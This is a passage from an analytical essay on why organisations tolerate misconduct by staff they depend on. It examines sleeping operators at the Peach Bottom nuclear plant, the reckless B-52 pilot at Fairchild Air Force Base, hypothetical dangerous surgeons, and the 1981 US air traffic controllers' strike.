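The behaviour of the new site manager, the retired rear admiral Dickinson Smith, is harder to interpret. He took over in May 1987 and within three weeks had put a hold on all transfer applications from shift operations staff, as one would expect of a manager who needed to keep everyone he had. But the president of the employees' association accused him of making threats at the same time. According to the complaint in Austin's packet, operators had to sign written reprimands or lose their jobs, and Smith raised the possibility that the press was right and the company should have replaced every operator. The association's president acknowledged that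 he had heard only one side. If his account is accurate, the shortage did not stop Smith from threatening dismissal, though judging by how few operators departed, he probably could not have dismissed many.

### The roster in October 1988

Eighteen months after the shutdown, the NRC listed the licensed staff the plant wanted and those it had.

| Post | Wanted | In place |
|---|---|---|
| Shift managers | 6 | 6 |
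| Shift supervisors | 12 | 12 |
| Reactor operators | 24 | 25, but 11 could work only during shutdown and refuelling |
| Backup shift managers | 2 | 2, one with an inactive licence and one with a restricted licence |
| Other staff and engineers with senior licences | 12 | 10, all with inactive licences |

The plant had 25 reactor operators, one more than it wanted, but only 14 of them could work a running reactor, and six crews of three need 18. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the plant had enough people to start one reactor and would have to wait for more full licences before starting the other. Dismissing even a few of the 14 over their past conduct might have delayed the restart of the first reactor as well.

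The ten people with inactive senior licences worked elsewhere at the plant and might have returned to shift work after some refresher training. We cannot tell from the 1988 figures whether the plant had a similar group in 1985.

The company tried several ways of building a reserve. In July 1987 it raised both the starting pay and the entry requirements for people on the path to a licence, who now needed at least two years of technical education after high school, Navy nuclear training or the equivalent. It let managers hire experienced people above the lowest grade and kept critical vacancies permanently open. Another 20 recruits were due to join in 1988. For the longer term, the Philadelphia Electric Company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* set a goal of 85 licensed staff.

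The company also tried to make better use of its existing operators, who spent much of their time on permits for isolating equipment before maintenance. It borrowed three licensed people from Hope Creek, another company's plant, to help with these permits, and planned a support group in which its own operators would take turns. The borrowed staff did no licensed work, but their help gave Peach Bottom's operators more time for it.

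Once it had enough people, the company intended to have seven licensed staff on each of the six shifts, or 42 in all, compared with the 30 its rules required. It wanted the extra people to reduce overtime and to let operators move into training, quality assurance and other daytime jobs. It did not mention dismissals as a reason, but twelve people beyond the minimum could also have covered for anyone dismissed, and would have made it much easier to suspend someone for a month.

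Some of the measures worked against the others. The company planned to help operators study for engineering degrees and to open careers for them outside the control room. This should attract recruits, but each operator who takes a daytime job has to be replaced on shift. A degree also makes it easier to find work elsewhere, so operators have less to fear from dismissal. The NRC warned that resignations and failed licence exams could hold back the whole programme.

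### Whether the shortage protected the operators

The company named four root causes of the plant's decline. Plant managers had led badly, and headquarters had been slow to see how serious the problems were. The station's culture dated from the company's coal and oil plants and from the years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The company had also been late to start training replacement operators. The NRC's staff accepted this as an adequate description of what had gone wrong.

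The company, as quoted by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributed the training failure to a lack of reserve operators to take over when others transferred, retired or resigned. Every shift had met the legal minimum, but the plant had too few people to relieve operators, deal with the paperwork or make sure someone directly supervised work on the plant floor. Many operators complained that extensive overtime was damaging their family lives.

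It is plausible that a manager spared an operator because he could not replace him, since a plant that already relied on overtime would have struggled to cover for someone it had dismissed. But this is an inference and not part of the explanation itself. A staff shortage can cause sleeping in the control room without affecting discipline.

The simplest possibility is that the operators were tired. They had been working long hours on a backward shift rotation, and after the company reversed the rotation they told the NRC that they felt less fatigued. Someone who dozes off after a long run of nights has not clearly decided to break a rule. Dismissing him would give his colleagues even more overtime, and they would probably fall asleep more often. But fatigue does not explain the video games or the rubber-band fights, and an operator who settles down for a planned nap is making a choice.

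The shortage also reduced supervision. In April 1986 a shift supervisor who was supposed to oversee work outside the control room told INPO that he seldom left it, because he was busy with equipment permits and maintenance requests. This might explain why nobody caught unlicensed staff sleeping in other buildings, but not much about the control room, where supervisors were present. INPO concluded that the shift superintendents had condoned what went on there.

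INPO put most of the blame on managers. In the papers that Austin forwarded, it argued that operators have much the same abilities and pride in their work at every American plant, and that management had created the climate in which Peach Bottom's operators misbehaved. Every plant had to meet the NRC's staffing rule, so a shortage of licensed operators cannot alone explain why Peach Bottom did so badly. Limerick, a newer plant with the same corporate management, performed at or slightly above the average, but INPO attributed its record partly to the proven staff whom the company had assigned there. INPO did not say where those staff came from. If some came from Peach Bottom, their transfer may have helped Limerick while worsening the shortage at Peach Bottom.

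INPO also criticised the company's relationship with the Independent Group Association, which represented its employees. The company had spent years trying to avoid a formal union, and INPO thought this had left its managers weaker than those at any American utility with a national union. The association could ask the company to delay a suspension until the personnel department had reviewed it. The company did not agree until July 1987, after the shutdown, that suspensions for major misconduct at its nuclear plants would start at once, with any appeal heard during the suspension or afterwards. It gave great weight to length of service when choosing new supervisors, so a new supervisor may well have had to discipline people he had worked beside for years.

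Ten spare operators would not have removed any of these obstacles. The Philadelphia Electric Company's own remedies suggest that it took them seriously. It promised to revise its disciplinary policy so that managers had enough authority to enforce nuclear standards, and to return authority over personnel from staff departments to line managers. If a lack of replacements had been the only thing stopping managers from acting, they would not have needed new authority.

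Many of the people who slept were not licensed operators, which is the best evidence against the argument. Interviewees said shift clerks slept too. One worker in the plant's radioactive waste control room lay asleep on a table under a coat, and unlicensed operators locked themselves in a shack with covered windows. A plant can presumably replace a clerk quickly. If managers also tolerated clerks sleeping, they had some reason other than the length of licence training.

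This comparison has limits because the clerks and operators worked the same shifts. A superintendent who lets his operators sleep will find it hard to punish a clerk for the same thing, so the operators' protection might extend to everyone around them. The records also contain no count of how often each group slept. But the uncorrected horseplay supports the same conclusion as the clerks' sleeping, and so does the timing. The plant was in a maintenance outage during INPO's visit in December 1985, six months after the NRC's inspector had seen an operator apparently asleep. The outage would have been a good time to remove someone if managers had been waiting for a less disruptive moment.

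Dependence more convincingly explains what happened after the shutdown. By then the allegations covered essentially every control room operator, and the company could not have dismissed them all without keeping the plant closed for much longer. It might have punished one man as a warning to the others in 1985, but in 1987 it removed the people in charge, retrained most of the others and left the fines to the NRC.

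### The guards found asleep in 2007

Twenty years later, people at Peach Bottom were again sleeping on duty, this time security guards, who need no reactor licence and far less training than an operator. They worked for a contractor, Wackenhut, and the plant now belonged to Exelon. One guard complained to his supervisors that colleagues were napping in the "ready room", where guards wait between patrols. When nothing changed, he filmed them, and a New York television station showed the video in September 2007.

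The supervisors' inaction is further evidence that managers can ignore sleeping staff even when they could replace them fairly easily. Exelon's response fits the argument about dependence better. The company ended Wackenhut's contract and set up its own guard force, first at Peach Bottom and then at its other nuclear plants, and the reactors kept running throughout. It could not have replaced its reactor operators in a comparable way.

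It is hard to know how much of this difference came from licensing. The guards' video was shown on television, which gave Exelon a strong reason to act quickly whoever was in it. Exelon could also punish a contractor without deciding what each guard deserved, and ending a contract does not necessarily remove the guards, because the new employer can hire them. The guards were not completely dispensable either, since a nuclear plant must keep enough of them on duty. A guard asleep in a waiting room is also a less immediate danger than an operator asleep at the controls, so managers may have judged the two cases differently even if guards and operators had been equally easy to replace.

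## The expert whom nobody will ground: a bomber pilot and surgeons

Peach Bottom was short of licensed operators, which gave its managers a reason to fear losing one. The commanders at Fairchild Air Force Base in Washington State had other pilots who could fly a B-52 bomber, yet they let a reckless one keep flying for three years. On 24 June 1994, Lieutenant Colonel Arthur "Bud" Holland was practising for an air show when he had to abandon a landing because another aircraft was on the runway. He began a tight turn around the control tower at about 250 feet. Three-quarters of the way round, the bomber banked past 90 degrees, stalled, clipped a power line and crashed, killing all four officers on board. One of them, Lieutenant Colonel Mark McGeehan, had asked a superior three months earlier to ground Holland.

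The Air Force investigated the crash twice. A safety board promised witnesses that it would not use their statements to punish them, and it kept its report confidential. A separate accident board concluded in a public report that Colonel William Pellerin, who was in charge of flight operations, should have grounded Holland, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Fairchild Crash Report Secrecy Lifted*.

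In *Darker Shades of Blue*, Kern (1995) reconstructed the three years before the crash from 49 testimonies to the accident board and 11 interviews of his own. He was an Air Force officer and was openly appalled. His witnesses also spoke after four people had died, when crew members had reason to remember warning their commanders, who had reason to forget it.

### The pilot who judged the others

Holland headed standardisation and evaluation for the 92nd Bomb Wing, the base's bomber unit. His job was to make sure its crews knew and followed the flying standards. He had more than 5,200 flying hours and had passed all 31 of his check rides, the flights on which an examiner tests a pilot.

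Holland's superiors admired him. One wing commander told the accident board that Holland was probably the best B-52 pilot in the wing and knew the regulations very well. The people who had to fly with him were more critical. A former instructor testified that Holland broke regulations or exceeded limits "virtually every time he flew". A captain who refused to fly with him said that Holland treated the refusal as a joke and kept inviting him along.

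Both groups may have been right. Kern distinguishes skill at the controls from airmanship, which includes the judgement to avoid dangerous manoeuvres. A check ride shows whether a pilot can follow the rules while an examiner watches, and Holland evidently could. His perfect record is therefore poor evidence of how he flew on other days. It does show that he had the skill to stay within the limits, so his repeated breaches were deliberate violations rather than errors.

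### Seven flights

Kern describes seven occasions when Holland broke the rules. In the table, bank is how far the wings tilt, and pitch is how far the nose points up or down.

| Date | What Holland did | What his superiors did |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 1991 | Exceeded bank and pitch limits at an air show and flew over the crowd | Nothing on record |
| 12 July 1991 | Flew past a ceremony at an estimated 100 to 200 feet, with steep turns | Possibly a spoken reprimand |
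| 17 May 1992 | Climbed at an estimated 60 degrees or more at an air show | The next operations chief threatened in private to ground him |
| 14–15 April 1993 | Flew too close to another bomber near Guam and let a crew member film from the bomb bay | Nothing on record |
| 8 August 1993 | Climbed at up to an estimated 80 degrees at an air show | Nothing on record |
| 10 March 1994 | Crossed a ridge at under 30 feet, where the minimum was 500 | A spoken reprimand |
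| 17 June 1994 | Exceeded the wing commander's limits in air show practice | Nothing on record |

In *Accountability*, a paper for the US Air War College, Battema (2012) reports that the bomber's technical manual allowed 15 degrees of pitch and 30 degrees of bank. Battema thought any one of the seven flights justified grounding Holland, and that two or three were serious enough to bring him before a board that could end his flying career.

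People disagreed about how much the managers at Peach Bottom knew, but the senior staff at Fairchild watched several of these displays in person. One pilot explained that complaining about the 1991 air show had seemed pointless because the entire wing staff had sat and watched it. Crozier's machine operators may have kept quiet because they needed the mechanics' goodwill, but the Fairchild crews seem to have done so because they assumed that their commanders already knew and did not mind.

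But the commanders did not always know the rules. Air show displays needed approval from higher headquarters, and the wing commander in 1992 assumed that someone had obtained it. His successor, Brigadier General James Richards, said that in 1993 he had insisted on a display within the regulations and looked to Pellerin for guidance. Pellerin said that he looked to Holland, so the commanders were relying on the pilot who was breaking the rules to tell them what the rules allowed.

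The crew member's video of the Guam flight clearly showed the violations. He later showed it to the deputy operations chief, who told him not to show parts of it to anyone. He also testified that the then squadron commander had used it to blackmail him into taking a scheduling job, and that the operations chief had said he did not want to know about it. The squadron commander denied the blackmail. The accounts conflict so badly that Kern thought several officers had probably lied to the investigators. We should therefore be cautious about any commander's explanation for doing nothing, including the flattering one that he never heard about the violations.

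By then, younger pilots were copying Holland. One tried Holland's steep climb at an air show in Canada, and his navigator recalled that their speed fell to 70 knots, about 80 knots below the minimum for that kind of flying. Another tried one of Holland's low, steeply banked turns at Roswell, New Mexico. The commander there grounded him and gave him corrective training.

### McGeehan's request

Holland frightened his crew on a flight over the Yakima bombing range on 10 March 1994. Captain Eric Jones, an instructor pilot in the co-pilot's seat, told him that they were too low and then pretended to feel ill to make him climb. Later, as they approached a ridge, Jones shouted at him to climb, got no response and pulled back the controls himself. They cleared the ridge by between 3 and 15 feet, according to crew members' estimates, and Holland laughed.

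The next day, Jones told Major Don Thompson, the squadron's operations officer, that he would never fly with Holland again, even if refusing ended his Air Force career. Thompson replied that other pilots had said the same. Thompson was a good friend of Holland's, but after seeing a video of the flight, he told McGeehan, the squadron commander, that it should be Holland's last. McGeehan agreed. Holland headed a wing section, so they could not ground him themselves, and McGeehan took the request to Pellerin.

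Pellerin asked for Holland's side. Holland said he had been showing junior crew members what the aircraft could do, and he promised not to break any more regulations. Pellerin reprimanded him but put nothing in writing, and decided not to restrict his flying. He did not watch the video, ask earlier commanders about Holland or tell the wing commander, Colonel William Brooks. McGeehan's widow said "They chose not to listen to him" in an interview quoted in The Seattle Times' *Fairchild B-52 Crash Report Said To Fault Command, Pilot* (1994).

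Holland seems to have concluded from the episode that he was safe from discipline. Jones testified that Holland came over to him, insulted McGeehan and boasted of having dealt with the attempt to ground him. A few weeks before the crash, Holland said that a senior officer might fly with him in the air show, but "I'm the boss in the air and I'll do what I want to do."

McGeehan decided that nobody in his squadron would fly with Holland unless McGeehan was also on board. When one of the squadron's navigators refused to fly with Holland for the air show, Lieutenant Colonel Ken Huston took the seat. According to Time's *Way, Way Off in the Wild Blue Yonder*, two of the three officers who died with Holland were on board because their subordinates were afraid to fly with him. The third was the wing's vice commander, Colonel Robert Wolff, whom Brooks had added that morning as a safety observer.

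This was brave and probably saved the lives of younger officers, but it also let Holland keep flying. A B-52 needs a crew, so Holland depended on his colleagues, whereas a surgeon with a long waiting list might not depend on any particular patient. In Emerson's terms, the crews had power over him. If everyone, including the senior officers, had refused to fly with him, he could not have taken off, whatever Pellerin had decided. It is unfair to blame McGeehan for missing this, because a refusal by a whole squadron might have looked like mutiny, and Pellerin could have ordered people to fly. McGeehan may also have hoped to do what Jones had done over the ridge.

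The limits that Brooks set in June were the last real chance to stop Holland. At a planning meeting on 15 June, Holland proposed turns at 65 degrees of bank. Brooks limited him to 45 degrees of bank and 25 degrees of pitch, both still above what the manual allowed. Two days later, Holland exceeded these limits with Pellerin on board. Brooks saw part of the flight from the ground and remarked that Holland was too low and banking too hard, but Pellerin told him that the display was "well within parameters", and Brooks took no further action. On the website This Day in Aviation, Swopes (2018) notes that the accident report needs three pages to list the rules Holland broke during his next and last display flight, which lasted 18 minutes.

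### Whether the wing needed him

Fairchild had qualified pilots who could have replaced Holland immediately. McGeehan, Jones and Captain Shawn Fleming were all instructor pilots. Fleming had also graduated from the Air Force's weapons school, and he thought it unconscionable that Holland was in charge of standards. Perhaps none of them could fly as well as Holland, but a display within the limits did not require his level of skill.

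Grounding a pilot also disrupts an organisation much less than dismissing him. Holland could have worked at a desk, and the wing would have kept his knowledge of the aircraft. He would probably have had to give up his post as chief evaluator, but an organisation can usually replace the person in charge of its flying standards, and it loses less by doing so when that person ignores them.

By June 1994 the wing had even less need of him. The Air Force was closing the bomber squadron, and most of its crews had already left for other bases. The aircraft that crashed was Fairchild's last B-52. The air show was optional, though losing crews might have left fewer people to fly it. Four days before the crash, a gunman killed several people in the base hospital, and commanders discussed cancelling the show but decided that it would help people recover. If they could consider cancelling it, they could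 presumably have held it without a bomber.

So the wing did not depend on Holland in a way that would have stopped its commanders from grounding him. They might still have believed that it did, which would make this a case of perceived indispensability, but the evidence for that is thin. Pellerin called choosing Holland for the 1994 show "a non-issue" because he was "Mr. Airshow", so he was clearly the automatic choice. The commanders whom Kern quotes said that Holland was very good, but none of them said that the wing could not manage without him.

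They may therefore have made a different mistake by thinking that dangerous manoeuvres were safe when Holland flew them. When a flight surgeon reported that someone had refused to fly with Holland, the wing's safety chief replied that Holland was a good pilot and had done the manoeuvres before. *Officer Pleads Guilty In Fairchild B-52 Crash* (The Spokesman-Review, 1995) reports that Pellerin later told a court he had once warned Holland against reckless flying because younger pilots might copy him and kill themselves. The worry was sensible, but it suggests that Pellerin thought the danger was mostly to people who lacked Holland's skill.

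A manager can check the roster to see whether someone is irreplaceable. The belief that a pilot is too good to crash is harder to correct, because a commander who holds it gets more confident each time the pilot lands. The flight over the ridge should have shaken that confidence, since the aircraft survived only because another pilot took over, but Pellerin heard Holland's account and did not watch the video.

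Holland was also allowed to break rules that had nothing to do with flying. He regularly left his car in a no-parking zone beside the wing's headquarters. When a captain asked how he got away with it, a lieutenant colonel said that he didn't know, "he just does". This looks much more like favouritism than a result of a shortage of bomber pilots.

Kern also thought the leaders may have been hoping that nothing would go wrong before the base closed or Holland retired. Holland was about to retire in 1994, and crew members heard this given as a reason to leave him alone. Waiting would have spared a commander an unpleasant conversation with a popular colleague, and in any given month there would probably have been no accident. Holland's approaching retirement also weakened the threat of discipline, because he had little career left to lose. But he could still lose the chance to fly, and flying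 seems to have mattered a great deal to him.

The Roswell case suggests that status protected Holland. The commander on the spot grounded a new aircraft commander for copying one of Holland's turns, but nobody ever grounded Holland. However, the two men had different superiors, and the officer at Roswell may have been stricter. It would be fairer to compare how one commander treated both men. The closest evidence concerns Colonel Weinman, who told crews on an exercise in Guam in 1990 that the next man to fly too low would have to explain why he should not be grounded and sent home. A year later, as wing commander at Fairchild, he watched the first of Holland's air shows in the table and apparently did nothing. Kern, who was in the room for the Guam warning, could find no explanation for the difference.

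### Warnings that left with the commander

Between 1991 and 1994 the wing had four commanders, three operations chiefs and three deputy operations chiefs, and the bomber squadron had five commanders. None of the reprimands Holland received was in writing. Kern thought he would have seen each change of command as a fresh start.

Colonel Capotosti's threat is the best example. He was about to become operations chief when he saw the May 1992 air show, and he told his wife that Holland would never fly another one while he held the post. He then told Holland in private that he would ground him permanently for another violation. The threat was probably credible, because Capotosti had little to lose by grounding Holland. But it was his alone, and by the next air show at Fairchild, in August 1993, Pellerin had the job and Holland flew the display. Holland's superiors kept starting the disciplinary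 process over, whereas in a factory or a power plant a final written warning stays in the file when the manager leaves, so a new manager can continue from the same step.

The turnover does not explain everything. Capotosti's predecessor, Colonel Julich, was operations chief for the first three flights in the table, and Pellerin held the post for the last three, so each had time to notice a pattern without consulting the files. Pellerin could also have telephoned Capotosti in March 1994 and watched a video that was available to him. Better records would have made it harder for him to treat the Yakima flight as a first offence, but only if he had looked at them.

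The wing commanders have a somewhat better excuse. Battema found no evidence that Richards told Brooks about Holland's flying when he handed over command in August 1993, and Pellerin did not pass on McGeehan's request. Brooks may have gone into the June planning meeting knowing only that his chief evaluator was a fine pilot who liked steep turns. But within two days he saw Holland disobey him.

In May 1995 Pellerin pleaded guilty to two counts of dereliction of duty. The first was for the missing approvals and his failure to keep the flights within the bank limits. The second was for not looking properly into Holland's fitness to fly after hearing complaints. Under the plea agreement, prosecutors dropped a third count, for failing to ground Holland, so the court never had to decide whether Pellerin should have acted on what he already knew.

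The judge told Pellerin that he had a "blind spot" about Holland and had treated him "as a special case", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Air Force Reprimands, Fines Colonel* (1995). The judge reprimanded Pellerin and docked his pay by $1,500 a month, about a quarter of his base pay, for five months. The prosecutor blamed Pellerin alone. Huston's widow called Pellerin a scapegoat and said that Richards had patted Holland on the back after the 1993 show. The Air Force charged neither Richards nor Brooks, but Battema found that Brooks received a letter of reprimand, lost a promotion to general, and testified against Pellerin in exchange for immunity.

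The widow's complaint is relevant to dependence because several commanders with different personalities, not just Pellerin, watched similar displays and did very little. This suggests that Holland's reputation, or the wing's habit of deferring to it, influenced each new commander, and that the problem went beyond one man's blind spot.

### When the expert is a surgeon

A hospital can have a much better reason than Fairchild had for keeping a dangerous expert. He may bring in a lot of money, or he may be one of the few people who keep a service open. Managers can easily exaggerate how much money he brings in.

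Suppose a surgeon does 300 operations a year and the hospital is paid $20,000 for each. If each operation costs the hospital $12,000 in staff time and supplies that it could save or use elsewhere, removing him would cost at most $2.4 million a year, rather than the $6 million that his colleagues may say he is worth. If half of his patients would accept another surgeon at the same hospital, the loss falls to $1.2 million a year. If the hospital can also recruit a successor in six months, the total loss is $600,000, a tenth of his colleagues' figure. A cautious manager would add the cost of recruitment and perhaps of a lawsuit, and subtract what the hospital might pay to patients whom he would otherwise have injured.

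The second kind of dependence can be real. Suppose two surgeons take turns on call for emergency heart operations on children. If the hospital suspends one, the other cannot safely be on call every night, and the unit may have to close within weeks. Children would then have to travel to another hospital, which could be dangerous for some of them. A mediocre surgeon would have the same protection as a renowned one. But if the hospital brought in a visiting surgeon to cover the surgeon's last long holiday, it could probably have suspended him for the same length of time.

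A hospital also has more trouble than an air base telling whether its expert is dangerous. Anyone at Fairchild could see a bomber pointing almost straight up, but a bad surgeon's results may look much like those of an unlucky one. Suppose an operation normally causes complications in 5% of patients, and a surgeon who does 100 a year has 10 complications instead of 5. An average surgeon has about a 3% chance of doing at least that badly through luck alone. In a hospital with 40 average surgeons who each do 100 of these operations a year, there is about a two in three chance that at least one will have 10 or more complications this year.

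A manager who wants to keep the surgeon can therefore reasonably ask for another year's figures, or argue that the best surgeons often get the most difficult patients, which might be true. Both replies are more respectable than any that Fairchild's commanders had, and they would work even better for a surgeon whom the hospital was afraid to lose.

Nurses and anaesthetists can often see what the figures don't show, such as whether a surgeon skips a safety check. Holland's crews likewise knew far more about his flying than the officers who admired it. Staff reports are not always fair, since people may complain about a colleague because he is rude. But when several staff independently refuse to work with a surgeon, a manager should ask why before considering how much he earns.

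A surgeon with a high complication rate may need training rather than punishment. The hospital should still stop him from operating in the meantime, because his patients face the same danger whatever his intentions. Suspending him is easier if a suspension is not an accusation. Pellerin might have found it easier to ground Holland for a month while watching the video than to declare him a reckless pilot.

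If a hospital lets the surgeon keep operating with a senior colleague beside him, Fairchild's experience suggests that the colleague's presence may not be enough to prevent harm. Jones saved the aircraft over the ridge because he was willing to take the controls from a superior. On the last flight, a squadron commander sat in the co-pilot's seat and the vice wing commander was aboard as a safety observer, but the bomber still crashed. Supervision would probably work better in surgery, which is slower, as long as the colleague has clear authority to take over and would not be embarrassed to use it.

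### The experts missing from the records

Disciplinary records are a poor guide to how often organisations protect experts they could replace, because they include only people who were disciplined. In Kern's account, the only pilot a commander grounds is the newcomer at Roswell. A researcher who compared grounded pilots with the rest might blame dangerous flying on inexperience, although the newcomer had learned the manoeuvre from the most experienced pilot in the wing. Studies of dismissed workers have the same weakness. They can show whether workers dismissed for misconduct were more productive than their colleagues, but they miss anyone whose employer thought them too valuable to dismiss.

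Famous disasters have the opposite bias. We know about Holland because he crashed. If an operations chief at another base quietly grounded a brilliant and reckless pilot in 1991, the pilot probably finished his career at a desk, and nobody wrote a case study. A better study would start with complaints, since crews complained about Holland long before anyone disciplined him. It would then track what happened to each person complained about, and compare experts with beginners who had done the same thing under the same commander. It would still miss cases where people had stopped bothering to complain.

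## Dismissing a whole workforce: the air traffic controllers of 1981

American air traffic controllers went on strike in August 1981 over pay and working conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, lost about two-thirds of its controllers in one morning. The government gave the strikers 48 hours to return, dismissed about 11,400 of them and restricted flights while it trained replacements. Although the dispute was not about a breach of safety practice, it is a good test of the claim that an organisation will not stop or slow its work to remove people it depends on.

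Firing the strikers was in one respect easier than ordinary discipline, in which a shift manager who suspends an operator causes a shortage. The strikers had already stopped working, so firing them took nobody off that day's roster, and the government gave up only the chance of getting them back.

### Why the controllers expected to win

The controllers' union, PATCO, wanted a 32-hour week and a separate pay scale. According to an FAA history published by ESC, a government service centre, the union's president, Robert Poli, warned that "the skies will be silent" if the talks failed. PATCO had sought a package costing more than $700 million. In June the two sides agreed on one costing about $40 million in its first year, but the union's board told members to reject it. Hurd and Kriesky (1986), in *"The Rise and Demise of PATCO" Reconstructed*, argued that controllers cared more about shorter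 hours and earlier relief through better pensions than about pay, and that autocratic managers had made them angry enough to strike.

AIN's *Control Issues 25 Years After Patco Strike* (2006) reports that PATCO expected air traffic to halt almost immediately. This was reasonable, because controllers normally needed four or five years to qualify fully, and any walkout was bound to be large, since PATCO would not strike unless 80% of all controllers voted for it. The union also had some reason to hope for a sympathetic government. It had endorsed Ronald Reagan for president in 1980, and he had held a friendly private meeting with Poli, as Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers’ Strike* recounts.

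The government had published a contingency plan that allowed for very few flights. But in the six weeks before the strike, the FAA secretly replaced it with one that let airlines schedule more than twice as many. PATCO's chief negotiator said afterwards that if the union had known this, it would have reconsidered its belief that a strike would nearly paralyse the system.

The threat of dismissal was also more serious than the controllers knew. Two days before the strike, Reagan (1981) wrote in *Diary Entry* that he would announce strikers had lost their jobs and would not be rehired. He was ready to carry out the threat, but the controllers did not expect him to, so it could not deter them. By keeping its new plan secret, the FAA made the strike easier to defeat but perhaps also more likely.

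The negotiator may have exaggerated, since he had led 11,400 people out of their jobs and had reason to blame missing information. Only about 875 of the roughly 12,300 strikers returned after Reagan's ultimatum, although about 65% of commercial flights were still running. Some may have thought Reagan was bluffing. Others were probably too angry or too loyal to their colleagues to go back, in which case an earlier warning would not have changed their minds.

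### How the FAA kept aircraft flying

The FAA had plans for handling 20%, 50% or 75% of normal traffic, according to FAA's *World* (1981), the agency's staff magazine. By ten o'clock on the first morning of the strike, officials saw that about 30% of controllers were staying at work, and they chose the 50% plan. They halved peak-hour flights at the 23 busiest airports, a list they soon cut to 22. Within days the system was handling at least 75% of its usual traffic.

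The FAA could keep most flights running with fewer controllers because an airport needs most of its controllers only for its busiest hours. Suppose an airport normally handles 60 flights an hour for four hours a day and 30 an hour for another twelve, or 600 in total. If the FAA caps every hour at 30, the airport still handles 480 flights, 80% of its normal traffic, while its peak hourly traffic falls by half. Airlines can recover some of the other 120 flights by moving them to quiet hours, such as the middle of the night.

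The FAA also increased the spacing between aircraft from 30 miles to 50 where many controllers were on strike. At first it refused instrument flight plans from most small private aircraft, but it soon left that decision to its regional centres. Within about a week, only Chicago was still refusing them.

About 3,000 supervisors went back to controlling traffic, and the armed forces eventually lent about 800 controllers. The FAA announced that it would hire about 1,500 temporary staff, including laid-off airline pilots, for support work. The supervisors were the most valuable reserve because they already knew the work. A reactor plant might similarly call on licence holders in its training department.

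### A decade of rebuilding

Time's *Turbulence in the Tower* reported that the FAA planned to triple the number of controllers it trained each year, from 1,800. But the recovery was slow. The figures below come from two reports titled *Aviation Safety*, one from 1986 and one later, by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government agencies for Congress.

| Date | Fully qualified controllers | Share of the number before the strike |
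|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | 13,205 | 100% |
| Just after the strike | About 3,400 | 26% |
| September 1985 | 8,315 | 63% |
| September 1990 | About 10,800 | 82% |

The government waived rules on how long controllers had to wait for promotion, which roughly halved the time they needed to qualify. But only about half of the recruits passed their training. The FAA could have recovered faster by rehiring the strikers, but a GAO survey found that over 60% of the workforce, and 85% of managers at the largest facilities, opposed rehiring some of them. According to Airways, 440 strikers eventually won reinstatement through appeals.

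The table somewhat overstates the shortage, because the FAA believed it had too many controllers before the strike and set a lower target afterwards. Ten years after the strike, the FAA was short of its overall staffing goal by about 700 controllers, or 4%, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991).

GAO's *FAA's Air Traffic Controller Staffing Standards* (1987) describes how the FAA kept enough controllers for peak hours before the strike but provided only minimum staffing afterwards. Overtime rose from 377,000 hours in 1980 to 908,000 in 1985. The government had won the dispute largely by using up its reserve, so a second mass dismissal in the mid-1980s would have been much harder.

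### Whether flying became less safe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, examined the system within weeks of the strike. *Air Traffic Control System* concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedures in order to keep aircraft flying. Most of the controllers the NTSB interviewed said that fatigue was not yet a serious problem, partly because working together through a crisis had raised their morale. They expected this boost to morale to wear off.

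Workloads were already rising. In a letter to the FAA, *A-81-145 through -147* (1981), the NTSB noted that Denver's tower sometimes handled 94% of its earlier traffic with 60% of its controllers, or over 50% more traffic per controller. NTSB investigators also saw a supervisor who was controlling heavy traffic himself wait four minutes for help he had requested.

The NTSB returned in 1982. By then national traffic had recovered to about its pre-strike level, with about half the workforce. In its follow-up letter, *Safety Recommendation(s) A-83-35 through -43*, the NTSB said the system had operated safely, judging strictly by how few accidents were due to air traffic control. But it thought the margin of safety was too thin. Many controllers were sometimes fatigued, and many supervisors were still too busy controlling traffic to supervise.

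A low accident count over such a short period is weak evidence of safety. Suppose control errors had caused one accident every two years on average before the strike, and the strike doubled the risk. There would still have been a 24% chance of no such accidents in the 17 months the NTSB examined, compared with 49% if the risk had not changed.

Smaller errors are more common, so they should be more informative. *Impact of Air Traffic Controllers' Strike on the Safety of National Airspace*, a study of errors reported between January 1980 and July 1982, found fewer of them per flight operation after the strike. But NTSB investigators checked radar recordings and found unreported cases of aircraft coming too close together. Controllers were mostly expected to report themselves or their colleagues, and a report was likely to lead to punishment.

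Controllers had failed to report errors before the strike too, so the decline in reported errors might be real. But with fewer supervisors watching, it was easier not to report them. If the share of errors reported fell from 60% to 30%, a 50% rise in actual errors would appear as a 25% fall in reported errors.

In January 1982 the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent body that promotes aviation safety, considered the system as safe as before the strike, but told the FAA to keep limiting traffic until it had more qualified staff. After comparing that evaluation with GAO's 1986 findings, the Foundation concluded that the system was no longer as safe. The 74 major facilities that GAO studied handled over 7% more traffic in the first half of 1985 than in the first half of 1981, and by September 1985 they had 43% fewer fully qualified controllers.

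Staff disagreed about how bad this was. Among controllers who worked with radar, 70% said they had to handle too much traffic at busy times. Their supervisors put the figure at 38% and facility managers at 4%. Controllers had an interest in reporting overwork and managers in denying it, so the supervisors may be the best guide, especially as many of them still controlled traffic themselves. Even by their estimate, over 2,000 people were overloaded. Yet most people in all three groups rated the system's overall safety as adequate or better.

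The government was therefore willing to reduce air traffic, but not for long enough to replace the controllers it had dismissed. Traffic recovered in less than two years, but the FAA was still short of experienced controllers nine years after the strike. GAO recommended restricting flights again until staffing and overtime met the FAA's own goals.

### Why the government could afford to dismiss them

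The airlines bore much of the cost. According to Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier*, they reported losing nearly $30 million a day. That was over a hundred times the daily cost that Peach Bottom's owner later reported for its shutdown. The FAA did not have to cover the airlines' losses, and the major airlines had endorsed its revised plan before the strike. The plan let them choose which flights to cancel, so they could presumably keep the most profitable ones. Many passengers stayed at home, and even the remaining flights were not full.

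Air traffic control can also slow down gradually. A reactor running at half power still needs the full crew required by law, so the plant with five operators cannot copy the FAA by producing less electricity. A hospital can slow down only partly, because it can postpone routine operations but not emergencies.

The government's powers as a state helped too. It could tell airlines when to fly, borrow military controllers, relax its own promotion rules and take strikers to court for breaking federal law. A private hospital whose surgeons walked out could do none of these things. The strikers also had few other places to use their skills, unlike the staff of the AI company OpenAI, who threatened in 2023 to leave for Microsoft.

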